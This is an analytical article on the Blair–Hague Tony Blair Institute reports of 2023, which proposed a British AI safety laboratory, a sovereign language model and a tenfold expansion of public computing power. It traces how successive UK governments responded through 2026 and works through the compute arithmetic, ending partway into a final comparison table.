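# The Blair–Hague reports of 2023 on a British national AI laboratory and sovereign computing power

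## The two reports of 2023 and the government they addressed

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a think tank in London, published two reports in which Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, called on the British state to rebuild itself around science and technology. The first, *A New National Purpose: Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, appeared on 22 February and covered innovation policy broadly. The second, *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*, appeared on 13 June and covered only artificial intelligence. It recommended a national laboratory for AI safety, an increase in public computing power ten times larger than the one the government planned, and an AI taskforce whose head would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak.

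Blair governed from 1997 to 2007. Hague faced him in the Commons as leader of the opposition for the first four of those years and later served as foreign secretary. The two agreed so rarely that their agreement was news, and City A.M.'s *Why Tony Blair and William Hague are calling for digital ID cards* opened with it. Two of the staff authors, Phillips in *S&T* and Westgarth in a summary of the first report, explained the pairing by comparing it to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney issuing a joint paper.

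That Blair and Hague came from rival parties was also part of their argument. On the day of the first report they published an article in The Times, *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On* (2023), arguing that neither left nor right would achieve much of what it wanted unless Britain led in science and technology. Blair told the BBC, for its report *Tony Blair and William Hague call for digital ID cards for all*, that the country needed a programme that would keep its direction through changes of government. Laboratories and supercomputers take years to build, and a policy that only one party supports can be dropped after the next election. Labour won the next general election, in July 2024.

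Neither Blair nor Hague is listed as an author of either report. Burt and Hersey, in *Tony Blair Institute calls for decentralized government-issued digital ID for all*, noted their absence from the February report's seven authors: Benedict Macon-Cooney, Jess Northend, James Phillips, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Luke Stanley, Tom Westgarth and Jeegar Kakkad. Four of the seven, Macon-Cooney, Phillips, Stanley and Westgarth (2023), wrote the June report. Seven other people contributed, and Blair and Hague signed the foreword. In its press release, *AI can shape the future of Britain* (2023), TBI called Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, the lead author. "Blair and Hague proposed" is therefore shorthand for a staff text that the two politicians put their names to. The June acknowledgements include researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk,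 three people at Google DeepMind and one at the chip designer Graphcore, so some of those thanked worked for firms with a direct interest in the advice.

The June text also exists in two slightly different versions. In the foreword on TBI's page, Blair and Hague wanted Britain to work with the European Union on regulation "aligned with US standards". The copy on Hague's website has Britain "working with its allies" instead, and its foreword does not mention American standards.

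### The February report and the "strategic state"

Blair and Hague began with Britain's decline. They argued that productivity had stagnated for almost 15 years, that public services cost more while working worse, and that the American and Chinese lead in technology could leave everyone else "trapped behind these two forces". They proposed a "strategic state", a phrase they never defined tightly. Roughly, they meant a government with science and technology at its centre and far more technical expertise than Whitehall has. It would probably be smaller than the present one in the long run, but better at delivering.

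Blair and Hague's main example was the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines very quickly. They regretted that its success had depended on an exemption from normal government processes, and that nobody had reformed those processes afterwards. They proposed making such exemptions routine for research and technology. A new unit spanning Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, modelled on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, would drive the agenda with the Prime Minister's authority. Outside experts could become "executive ministers" who ran programmes themselves and answered to Parliament without the usual appointment to the House of Lords. The main research funders would get seven- to ten-year budgets.

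Blair and Hague criticised the Treasury most. They complained of "policymaking by accountant" and wanted to curtail the value-for-money tests that officials apply to research spending, since such tests suit roads and hospitals, whose results officials can estimate in advance, much better than experiments. Scientists, including foreign ones, would judge the programmes instead. The argument about uncertainty has merit, but the report says little about the drawbacks of this change. People inside a field would be judging how well that field had spent public money, and the generalists who now ask awkward questions would have less power to ask them.

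AI was a small part of the first report. Blair and Hague presented it as one of three technologies that would shape the coming decades, alongside biotech and climate technology, and gave each its own section. They also proposed merging Britain's over 5,300 defined-benefit pension schemes into 100 or fewer, so that the money could back growing companies, and giving critical infrastructure planning permission within six months. Other recommendations covered university spinouts, visas, school software, health records and a digital identity for every resident. About five of the forty-odd recommendations deal mainly with AI. Blair and Hague wanted Britain to develop its own general-purpose AI systems, supply researchers with supercomputers, lead a multilateral scientific effort on safe AI, prepare rules for general-purpose systems and restrict AI exports to authoritarian states. The report already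 outlined several of the larger proposals made in June.

### Why a second report followed, and the terms it used

In *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, the co-author Tom Westgarth says the team was thinking about a sequel on AI "as soon as we had hit publish" on the first report. Events strengthened the case for one. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had gained 100 million users in two months. GPT-4, a much stronger model from the same company, followed on 14 March 2023, three weeks after the February report. Later that month, Elon Musk and other prominent figures proposed a pause in AI development in an open letter. International Business Times UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* still presented the proposal as a current controversy when the government announced the taskforce in April. At the end of May,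 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Westgarth thought voters would raise AI with canvassers in the 2024 election campaign, an idea that had seemed "pretty nutty" six months earlier.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wrote that the government's advisers had missed both the transformer, the network design behind systems like ChatGPT, and its use in language models until ChatGPT made headlines. They thought Britain relied too heavily on one American-owned company, Google DeepMind, and was losing ground to laboratories abroad.

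Much of the June report depends on four terms. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for that work, usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Chip makers first designed GPUs for video games, which require many simple calculations at once, and neural networks turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, relied on GPUs and set off a surge of private investment.

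A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that a developer trains once, on huge volumes of text, images, video or audio, and that others can then adapt to many tasks. The insideHPC article *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) gave ChatGPT and Google Bard as examples. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one of them in June 2023 but has long since been surpassed.

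Macon-Cooney and colleagues emphasised compute because they saw its growth as the main cause of progress in the strongest models. They estimated that the compute used in training was doubling roughly every six months. Twenty doublings in ten years would multiply it by a little over a million (2²⁰), which is how they arrived at training runs a million times larger within a decade. They doubted that the pace would fully hold, but even three years of it would bring six doublings, a factor of 64. A government that orders a computer in 2023 for delivery in 2026 has to plan for that growth, which explains much of the report's urgency.

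### What the government had already started

Sunak was a receptive reader. He had become Prime Minister in October 2022, and as chancellor he had funded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder free of many normal government controls. In a lecture in February 2022, he had blamed slow growth on weak investment in research and capital. ConservativeHome's *Blair, Hague and digital ID* (2023) even suggested that the February report had "an audience of one".

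He had also moved before either report came out, or between the two:

- On 7 February 2023 Sunak (2023) told Parliament that he had created four new departments, one of which was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose job, in the UK government's *Making government deliver for the British people* (2023), was to make Britain the home of the next great discoveries.
- In March an expert panel, which Sunak had set up as chancellor, completed the Future of Compute Review, and the Budget put about £900 million towards an "exascale" supercomputer (one that does a billion billion calculations a second) and a pool of accelerators for researchers, the AI Research Resource.
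- On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce.

Blair and Hague cannot have prompted the creation of DSIT, which was two weeks old when they called it "a very welcome step" in February. The compute review was also well under way by then, and they asked ministers to carry out its recommendations in full before they were published. Their influence on the taskforce is less clear, since it came two months after the February report. Its announcement, as quoted in Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), promised to build "sovereign" national capabilities, and Blair and Hague had used the same adjective for the AI systems they wanted. The shared word is weak evidence of influence, though, because ministers had other reasons to worry about dependence on foreign technology.

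By 13 June, the government had a department, a budget for computers and a taskforce. Macon-Cooney and colleagues called the budget and the taskforce "important steps" and asked for them to be larger, faster and freer of Whitehall. They also asked for a new safety laboratory, to which they gave the placeholder name Sentinel.

### How the June report is arranged

The June report makes more than fifty recommendations in three groups. The first group is about reorganising the state: more money for science and technology, better advice to Number 10, and a stronger taskforce. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted extra resources on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway. To avoid adding greatly to the national debt, they proposed taking the money from other large commitments, without choosing which ones. They also wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, the government's existing AI advisory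 body.

The second group of proposals sets out how Britain could lead on safe AI. Sentinel is the central proposal, and the others cover research, regulation and international agreements. The third group, on the use of AI in the economy and public services, is more varied. It covers robotics, the electricity grid and open-source models, as well as the expansion of public computing power and the rules for who may use it, which might have been expected under safety. The discussion below leaves out the proposals on deepfakes, retraining, public-service delivery and digital identity.

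Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet "lay out a definitive plan", and they admitted that the path to some long-term aims was unclear.

### How the press received them

Most of the coverage in February was about digital identity. Blair had tried to introduce identity cards as Prime Minister and the coalition government had scrapped the scheme, and this history gave the BBC its headline. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the BBC that the new system "would be one of the biggest assaults on privacy ever seen". Burt and Hersey pointed out that the word "card" does not appear in the report and that its section on digital identity is short.

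Those who read further tended to write about Whitehall. Times Higher Education's *End Treasury meddling and restructure UKRI, say Blair and Hague* (2023) opened with research funding, and Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* opened with the attack on the Treasury. A leading article in The Times said the report "should be required reading in government, the City and beyond" (quoted in Phillips, 2023). ConservativeHome's columnist thought the report was closer to Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser and a long-standing critic of the civil service, than to George Orwell. The columnist was sympathetic but expected Sunak to lack the time and room to deliver most of it.

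The June report had a narrower subject and was covered less widely. TBI launched it during London Tech Week, where Sunak was also speaking about AI, and The Independent covered it under the headline *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*. The investor Nathan Benaich, who sat on the launch panel, called it "well-worth reading in full" in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, though he was not a neutral judge, since both reports thank him for his help. The sharpest reply came from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose AI work Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to wind down. Its director, Adrian Smith, told Times Higher Education, for *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023), that TBI had not consulted widely and that its comments on his institute were "ill-informed". The same week, The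 Economist's *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023) welcomed Sunak's enthusiasm for AI but judged that his plans fell short.

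## The proposal for a government-backed British language model

In February 2023 Blair and Hague proposed that the British government should have its own equivalent of ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore draft, summarise and answer questions. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought such systems could soon support much of what public services do. Under the heading "Sovereign General-Purpose AI Capability", they recommended that the government start by buying models from a consortium of British AI firms. At the same time it would set up an elite public research effort, modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, so that the state had its own experts and owned some of the technology. "Sovereign" here described the models, which the government would control directly.

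Blair and Hague argued for the model mainly on the grounds that, if the whole economy was going to run on these systems, relying entirely on outside suppliers would put national security and competitiveness at risk. They also expected direct control to bring new research to users faster and to give universities access to the frontier. Private firms were already spending billions, so they warned that there might be only "a few months" in which policy could help British firms and the public sector catch up.

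Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the government to reserve part of its planned supercomputing capacity for the model. Departments would bid for time, and a board of experts convened by Number 10 and the Cabinet Office would choose between the bids. They thought that in the longer run the state should manage computing power, and perhaps general-purpose AI too, as a utility like water or energy.

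The recommendation gives no price and names no firms, and its window of a few months is hard to reconcile with founding a laboratory. Buying from domestic firms also gives less protection than it seems to, because foreign companies can buy those firms. Macon-Cooney and colleagues complained about such sales elsewhere in the report. Google had bought DeepMind, and Germany's BioNTech had just bought the London company InstaDeep for £562 million. They also named Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, as a possible source of sovereign capability in chips, but SoftBank of Japan bought it in 2024.

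The government's AI Council had made the case two months before Blair and Hague did. Its draft memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), warned ministers against "handing the keys" of an important technology to overseas companies. The council was more specific about security than Blair and Hague were. It thought hostile states could use language models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, or to search everything ever written online for clues to the identity of undercover agents. It also wanted the public sector to buy from specialist firms that were British founded, headquartered and owned. But it recommended only that government, industry and universities examine the options and draw up a plan.

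### The smaller model proposed in June

In June, four months later, Macon-Cooney and colleagues made a much smaller proposal. They asked the government to fund an open-science, multilingual model similar to Bloom, which researchers could use for less than £40 an hour. They no longer asked for a consortium, or for a model to run public services. More than a thousand volunteer researchers had worked on Bloom, training it on a French public supercomputer and releasing it in 2022. It handles 46 human languages, and anyone can download it.

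The British version would have been less open than that. Users would have reached it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, on a cloud service with controlled access. Macon-Cooney and colleagues were worried about the recent leak of LLaMA, a capable model from Meta, which they thought had helped criminals as well as start-ups. Controlled hosting would keep the development process open and still let the operator block misuse. But researchers who can only send requests cannot examine or freely alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and many researchers want open models so that they can do this.

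Other parts of the February plan survived in different forms. The elite public research effort became Sentinel, which was meant to understand frontier AI rather than advance it. The AI Research Resource would offer researchers access to chips and to existing companies' models. The authors did not explain the change, but their figures suggest that cost may have been a reason. They estimated that training runs for models like OpenAI's cost hundreds of millions of dollars and expected billion-dollar runs soon.

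The price they gave for the smaller model was much lower than those sums. They wrote that a similar open-source version of LLaMA had cost £1.5 million to train, "a shrewd investment that even a constrained state could make". They cited no source and did not say which version they meant. The figure is about right for renting the chips for one successful training run. Meta reported that the largest of the original LLaMA models took about a million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, a plausible price in 2023, that comes to $2 million, or roughly £1.6 million.

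If that is what the £1.5 million covers, it leaves out most of the cost of a working service: salaries, collecting and cleaning data, experimental and failed runs before the final one, and the computers that answer users' requests. The money would also have bought a model far weaker than GPT-4. The government could easily have afforded such a model as a research tool, but it would not have reduced Whitehall's dependence on American suppliers, which was the reason for wanting a national model.

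### "BritGPT" in Parliament

The idea, which the press called "BritGPT", reached Parliament on the day of the February report, when Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the AI Council, appeared before MPs. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Joseph described a long-running arms race between American and Chinese technology companies and called for "a national investment in LLMs" (large language models). He still ranked Britain third in the world for AI, and thought it had the expertise but lacked someone to bring the companies, universities and public bodies together. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, backed him at the same hearing. Tech Monitor reported that she was particularly concerned about who would control models that worked on NHS data.

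Supporters of a "sovereign capability" wanted different things. A guest editorial for the Foundation for Science and Technology described options ranging from a "moonshot" to build British models from scratch to simply licensing the technology. In April 2023, an AI Council subgroup led by Neil Lawrence produced a second briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*. One of its ideas was a "proving ground", where researchers and practitioners would work together on the practical problems of using AI for national priorities. The new Foundation Model Taskforce's original remit included "sovereign capabilities", but it soon turned to safety.

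The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined the proposal most fully, in its 2023 inquiry into large language models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, whether the government might commission a model from an established developer and run it in Britain on public data. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Camrose agreed a sovereign model had advantages "in principle" but wanted to wait for evidence. His test was whether there were uses for which the government could not get good commercial terms elsewhere. He added that public spending on supercomputers kept the option open.

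The committee reported in February 2024. In the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), peers compared three ways for the government to get a model of its own:

- Buying a commercial model off the shelf would be quick and cheap, but the government would know too little about its safeguards, biases and handling of data, and would depend on the supplier.
- Building one from scratch would give the most control, at high cost and high risk, and would take a kind of research that peers thought government did badly.
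- Commissioning one would let an outside developer do the training while the government set the standards, held a licence and ran the model on its own secure machines.

Peers preferred the third route and recommended that the government explore its feasibility. Departments could then adapt smaller versions to their own work. The committee cited Blair and Hague's February report on the benefits of a domestic model, so the proposal clearly had some effect on the debate. But peers adopted only the part that involved buying. They considered the state "ill-suited" to in-house development, whereas Macon-Cooney and colleagues had wanted a public laboratory to make the state better at such work. Peers also thought it too early to use language models in critical infrastructure or the legal system.

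When Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, next appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the chair asked why her department had already issued a statement rejecting the report's findings. In the formal reply in April, Donelan (2024) wrote that a sovereign model was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" at that stage, because the market was immature and changing very rapidly. She said the government would improve openly available models for its own use and keep the question under review. Blair and Hague had argued the opposite 14 months earlier, justifying state involvement by saying the technology was "sufficiently mature".

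### Whether Britain should have built one

Much of the argument depends on cost, and the figures cited differ by a factor of a million because they cover very different things.

| Sum | What it pays for | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | Stanford's GPT-3-like model, adapted from LLaMA | Macon-Cooney and colleagues |
| £1.5 million | Training an open model similar to LLaMA | Macon-Cooney and colleagues |
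| $40–100 million | Renting cloud computers to train one large model | Epoch, a research group, in evidence to the House of Lords |
| $300–600 million | Building and maintaining the infrastructure for large models | Epoch, in the same evidence |

Epoch's estimates are the relevant ones for anything like the February proposal. The taskforce's £100 million would have paid for one such training run, with little left for staff or for running the model. A state that planned to spend about £900 million on supercomputers could afford that, but it is a lot to pay for a model that would so quickly be out of date.

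The June report relied on a six-month doubling time for the compute used by leading models. If the government had ordered a model as large as the best of the day and received it two years later, the newest commercial models would, after four doublings, have used 16 times as much compute. The government would then have had to pay again, at a higher price, or ask civil servants to use a model much worse than the ones on their phones. The Royal Statistical Society told the Lords inquiry that cheaper models needing less compute might become more capable. That would help commercial competitors as much as a British model.

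Security of supply is a better argument. A foreign company can raise its prices, change a model with little warning or withdraw it, possibly on the orders of its own government. Any of these would disrupt a department that had built its casework around that model. A British model on British machines would remove this risk, though not the dependence on imported chips, which also worried Macon-Cooney and colleagues in June.

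Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer much of the same protection for less money. A department can run such a model on its own machines and train it further on its own data, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Stanford's $600 paid only for this further training, which is much cheaper than the original training that Meta had already paid for. The department still cannot control whether the developer releases a successor, and it may never learn exactly what was in the original training data. In December 2022 the AI Council expected open models to develop too slowly to be a substitute, but by April 2024 the government had chosen to use them.

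Open-weight models also answer most of the argument that the government needs a British model for bargaining power. A government with a usable alternative can refuse a bad deal, and Camrose's test about commercial terms matters here. But the alternative only has to be good enough to make the refusal believable, so it need not be British or the best in the world.

Britain could not gain experience of making models by downloading them. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, told the House of Lords inquiry that work on commercial models taught many of the skills needed for AI safety, and that Britain would lack the capability to benefit if it took no part in "building or testing models". This is probably the strongest reason for the public research effort in the February report. But Draief's statement also covered testing, and a state can test other people's models more cheaply than it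 can train its own. Britain soon chose to learn this way through its AI Safety Institute.

The case for a national language model is much stronger where the country has unusual data to train it on, and health may be such a case. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer and machine-learning pioneer who joined the Lords in 2024, dismissed the plan for a bespoke public-sector language model as "pointless", according to The Stack. But in the House of Lords that November, in the *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024), he called for a sovereign AI capability trained on linked NHS records, without reliance on closed models such as OpenAI's. The two positions are consistent. A general British chatbot would learn from much the same public text as its American competitors and would probably be worse. The NHS, however, holds records that no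 competitor has, for a population of 67 million people who nearly all get most of their care from it, and there are good reasons not to give those records to a foreign company.

### Investment and adoption after 2024

After taking office, the Labour government put its money into companies and research assets. In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, recommended a new unit to secure a British stake in frontier AI. The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit inside DSIT with up to £500 million in funding. That is slightly more than Epoch's highest estimate for the infrastructure behind large language models, but the unit has a wider job that includes backing British firms and creating useful data. One of its first commitments was up to £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium measuring how drug molecules attach to proteins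 so that AI developers can train models on the results. This is close to Tarassenko's reasoning, which favours paying for data that others lack and letting many developers use it.

Support for open-source developers has been more modest. In July 2025 the government announced a fellowship, funded with $1 million from Meta, that would bring AI engineers into departments for a year to build public-sector tools with open models. The scheme gives the state some of the in-house skill that Blair and Hague wanted, at very little public expense, but foreign companies still control the underlying models.

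TBI has also changed its mind, and now sees wide adoption of AI as Britain's best hope. The February 2023 report already proposed a national model mainly to spread AI through public services, but it argued that Britain could not safely do this with other people's models. TBI now accepts more dependence on those models in return for benefits that Britain can have without first catching up with OpenAI.

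## The proposal for ten times more public computing power

Training a British language model would have required British computers, and in early 2023 the state owned few that could do it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues pointed out in February that Britain supplied 1.3 per cent of the combined computing power of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Finland and Italy each supplied more, and the United States and China together supplied over half.

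A single purchase can move a country a long way up the table. Finland and Italy each owed their place mainly to one new machine (LUMI in Kajaani and Leonardo in Bologna) that the European Union had helped to pay for. Owners also choose whether to enter their machines, and cloud companies mostly don't. Although the list is a fair guide to public scientific computing, it is a poor guide to AI because most large models are trained in commercial data centres that never appear on it.

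### The plan that Blair and Hague thought too small

The government's own experts agreed that Britain was behind. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice-president of research at Google, chaired the panel that wrote the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). He and four colleagues found that Britain had no computer in the world's top 25, bought its machines piecemeal and had no long-term plan for them. AI researchers were among the worst served. The world's fastest computers had become 626 times faster since 2010, but the largest machine-learning models needed ten billion times as much compute as they had about a decade earlier.

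Ghahramani's panel recommended an AI Research Resource (AIRR), to open by summer 2023, and an exascale supercomputer. Tech Monitor gave the recommended size of the AIRR as 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators. The panel preferred to build the supercomputer in phases, with the first in 2023 and the full machine in 2026, so that researchers would be ready to use it. It argued that the market alone would not meet the need, because the technology changes quickly and the investments are risky and expensive.

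In June, Macon-Cooney and colleagues called both purchases inadequate. They wrote that 3,000 accelerators were "a mere ten per cent" of what OpenAI had used to train one model. The exascale machine, in their estimate, would let the entire British state train about one model of GPT-4's size, four years after OpenAI had done it. They asked for:

- 30,000 accelerators in the AIRR, a number that the AI taskforce would review regularly, with stricter checks on the heaviest users;
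- exascale capacity within a year, which meant by the middle of 2024, "renting compute time if necessary";
- extra money for science and technology on the scale of the HS2 railway or Labour's planned green investment fund, with a large share for AI.

In their foreword, Blair and Hague described the proposal as an increase in computing capacity ten times greater than the planned increase. That was true only of the accelerators. The exascale machine would have been the same size as already planned, but ready two years earlier.

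### How long 30,000 chips would take to train GPT-4

The time a training run takes depends on four numbers:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (individual multiplications and additions). OpenAI is thought to have used Nvidia's A100 chips, launched in 2020, which Nvidia rates at 312 trillion operations a second for the kind of arithmetic used in training. A real training run achieves only a share of that peak speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For a run of this size, 35 per cent is a reasonable figure.

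An A100 running at 35 per cent utilisation does about 109 trillion useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 71 days. With 3,000 chips the same run would take 707 days, and the model would be nearly two years out of date when it was finished. On these assumptions, Macon-Cooney and colleagues were right that 3,000 A100s would not let anyone in Britain work at the frontier.

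But "accelerator" is not a fixed unit. By 2023 a top-spec accelerator was Nvidia's H100, which the company rates at 989 trillion operations a second, a little over three times the A100's speed. If the utilisation stays at 35 per cent, the results change a good deal:

| Chips | Days to train a model like GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 3,000 A100s | 707 |
| 3,000 H100s | 223 |
| 30,000 A100s | 71 |
| 30,000 H100s | 22 |

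Three thousand H100s have the computing power of about 9,500 A100s, so the smaller plan was closer to a third of OpenAI's resources than to a tenth. Macon-Cooney and colleagues overstated the gap by counting chips without allowing for their speed. Every row in the table also assumes that one team has all the chips and that none break down. The AIRR was for hundreds of teams, so nobody would have trained a GPT-4 on it in either 71 or 223 days.

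### Why an exascale rating is a poor guide to AI

Supercomputer ratings come from a test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Simulations of weather or aircraft need that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precision, so developers usually train them with 16-bit numbers, which carry only two or three significant digits and which a chip can process much faster.

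The two measures differ widely for Frontier, an American machine that in 2022 became the first on the TOP500 list to pass exascale. According to the *UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023), it has 37,888 GPUs and sustains 1.194 exaflops on Linpack, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. AMD, which makes the GPUs, rates each at 383 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole machine's peak for AI is about 14.5 exaflops, twelve times its Linpack result. At 35 per cent utilisation, it could train a model like GPT-4 in about 46 days. Treating the Linpack score as the training speed would wrongly give 194 days.

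The ratio varies between machines, depending on the chips, the links between them and whether the software suits both. An exascale computer built mostly from ordinary processors could be excellent for climate science but mediocre for AI, and a cluster of AI chips could train models quickly despite a low Linpack score.

This makes the June estimate of one GPT-4-sized model for the entire British state hard to interpret. Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave no time period, and any computer can train any model if it runs long enough. A machine like Frontier could train about eight such models a year if it did nothing else. They did say that many other kinds of research would share the British machine, and if AI got an eighth of its time, it could train about one such model a year. But if they read the exascale rating as the machine's speed for AI work, they underestimated what the government was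 buying.

### What Sunak's government bought and promised

In September 2023 Sunak's ministers chose the University of Bristol to host Isambard-AI, the main machine of the AIRR. In November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they raised the AIRR's budget from £100 million to £300 million. Of this, £225 million went to Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-type GPU with an ordinary processor. A first phase with 168 of these chips was working in 2024, and the full machine opened in July 2025.

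The smaller AIRR machine, Dawn, is at the University of Cambridge. It has 1,024 Intel GPUs, and its first users started in early 2024. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) gives the total investment in both machines as £250 million, somewhat less than the sum announced at Bletchley.

Isambard-AI's launch publicity credited it with 21 exaflops of "AI performance", which made it sound far beyond exascale. Its Linpack score is about 0.22. Both numbers are correct, as is a third:

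| Kind of arithmetic | Isambard-AI's speed in exaflops |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured on Linpack | 0.22 |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | 5.4 |
| 8-bit, theoretical peak, skipping zeros | 21.6 |

The largest figure assumes that the chip uses very short numbers and skips half the calculations because one of the values is zero. Few training runs can take full advantage of both. The 16-bit figure is the right one to compare with the earlier arithmetic. At that speed, Isambard-AI could train a model like GPT-4 in about 123 days.

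In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine. It would cost £800 million, and ministers expected a first phase in 2025. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised another £500 million for AI computing over two years in November's Autumn Statement, which took the planned total above £1.5 billion.

Judging by the price of Isambard-AI, the June demands would have cost roughly £2 billion. Isambard-AI cost £225 million for 5,448 chips, with their building and cooling, or about £41,000 per chip. At that price, 30,000 chips would cost £1.24 billion, and Edinburgh's £800 million makes up the rest. Sunak's government had promised about three-quarters of the £2 billion within six months of the June report. Hunt's £500 million would have paid for some 12,000 more chips, for a total of around 18,600. That is well short of 30,000, but the chips would have been much faster than the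 ones OpenAI used.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted HS2-scale spending on science and technology generally, over several decades. The official cost range for the first phase of the railway, from London to Birmingham, was £35–45 billion at 2019 prices, about twenty times the cost of the computers. In October 2023 Sunak cancelled the northern leg of HS2, but he promised the savings to other transport projects.

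The plans fell furthest short on speed of delivery. They produced no exascale capacity by mid-2024, and buying a machine could hardly have done so in time. Germany ordered Europe's first exascale computer, JUPITER, in October 2023, and it reached exascale performance two years later. Renting was more realistic. In November 2023 Microsoft entered Eagle, a machine with 14,400 H100s in its commercial cloud, in the TOP500 list with a Linpack score of 0.56 exaflops. A government with enough money could in principle have rented something similar, though AI companies around the world were trying to get the same chips.

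### Labour's cancellation and the plans that followed

On 2 August 2024, four weeks after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these plans. It dropped the £800 million machine in Edinburgh and the £500 million from the Autumn Statement. It kept Isambard-AI and Dawn, whose funding was already committed. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the rest without funding it. A few days earlier, the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced a £22 billion gap in that year's public finances. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million preparing a building.

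Conservatives replied that the money had been there, and Salmon describes "protracted arguments" between the two parties about this. Departments' agreed budgets ran only to March 2025, and most of the spending on an exascale computer would have come later, so a minister could announce the machine in good faith and a successor could truthfully say that it had no budget. The episode casts some doubt on Blair and Hague's belief that a cross-party programme would survive a change of government, because Labour did not object to the machine's purpose but still cancelled it to save money in a difficult year.

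Labour changed course within months. In January 2025 it accepted the main compute recommendation in Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. The OECD policy database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) records a £1 billion commitment for this. In June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The UK Compute Roadmap, published that July on the day Isambard-AI fully opened, combined the two commitments and set the twentyfold target at 420 exaflops.

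This figure uses the same generous measure as Isambard-AI's launch, which counts calculations with 8-bit numbers and skips zeros. By that measure, 420 exaflops equal about 106,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, or three and a half times the number that Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted. Newer chips are faster, so the government will need far fewer. The goal is still modest by the standard of the June 2023 report. Twentyfold growth in five years means that the AIRR doubles every 14 months, whereas Macon-Cooney and colleagues had assumed that the computing power used for leading models doubles every six months. If that pace held, the computing power used for leading models would grow about a thousandfold in the same five years.

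The next plans came at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a strategy that Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) described as support for British AI start-ups. The money was in the AI Hardware Plan. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reported that the £1.1 billion would pay for a new national supercomputer and support for British chip firms. Capacity's *UK government commits £400m to AI chip purchases in sovereign compute push* (2026) reported that the supercomputer would get £750 million, of which £400 million was for chips. That £400 million included £150 million for a new generation of chips built for inference, the work of running a finished model.

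The new computer appears to be a separate project from Edinburgh's, although the two are easy to confuse because they have the same price. Edinburgh's should start work in 2028, whereas The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* gives 2030 for the new one.

With the purchases of 2023, Sunak's ministers mostly wanted to get good chips to researchers quickly. The UK government's 2026 *UK AI Hardware Plan* is instead about chips as an industry, with sections on innovation, skills, procurement and investment. In its announcement, the government gave economic growth, jobs and national security as reasons to develop the technology at home.

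### What Britain had running in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the AIRR still relied on Isambard-AI and Dawn, which together had 6,472 accelerators when first installed. That count excludes an extension at Cambridge, which ministers promised £36 million for in January 2026 and expected to open that spring.

| | Future of Compute Review | Blair and Hague, June 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
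|---|---|---|---|
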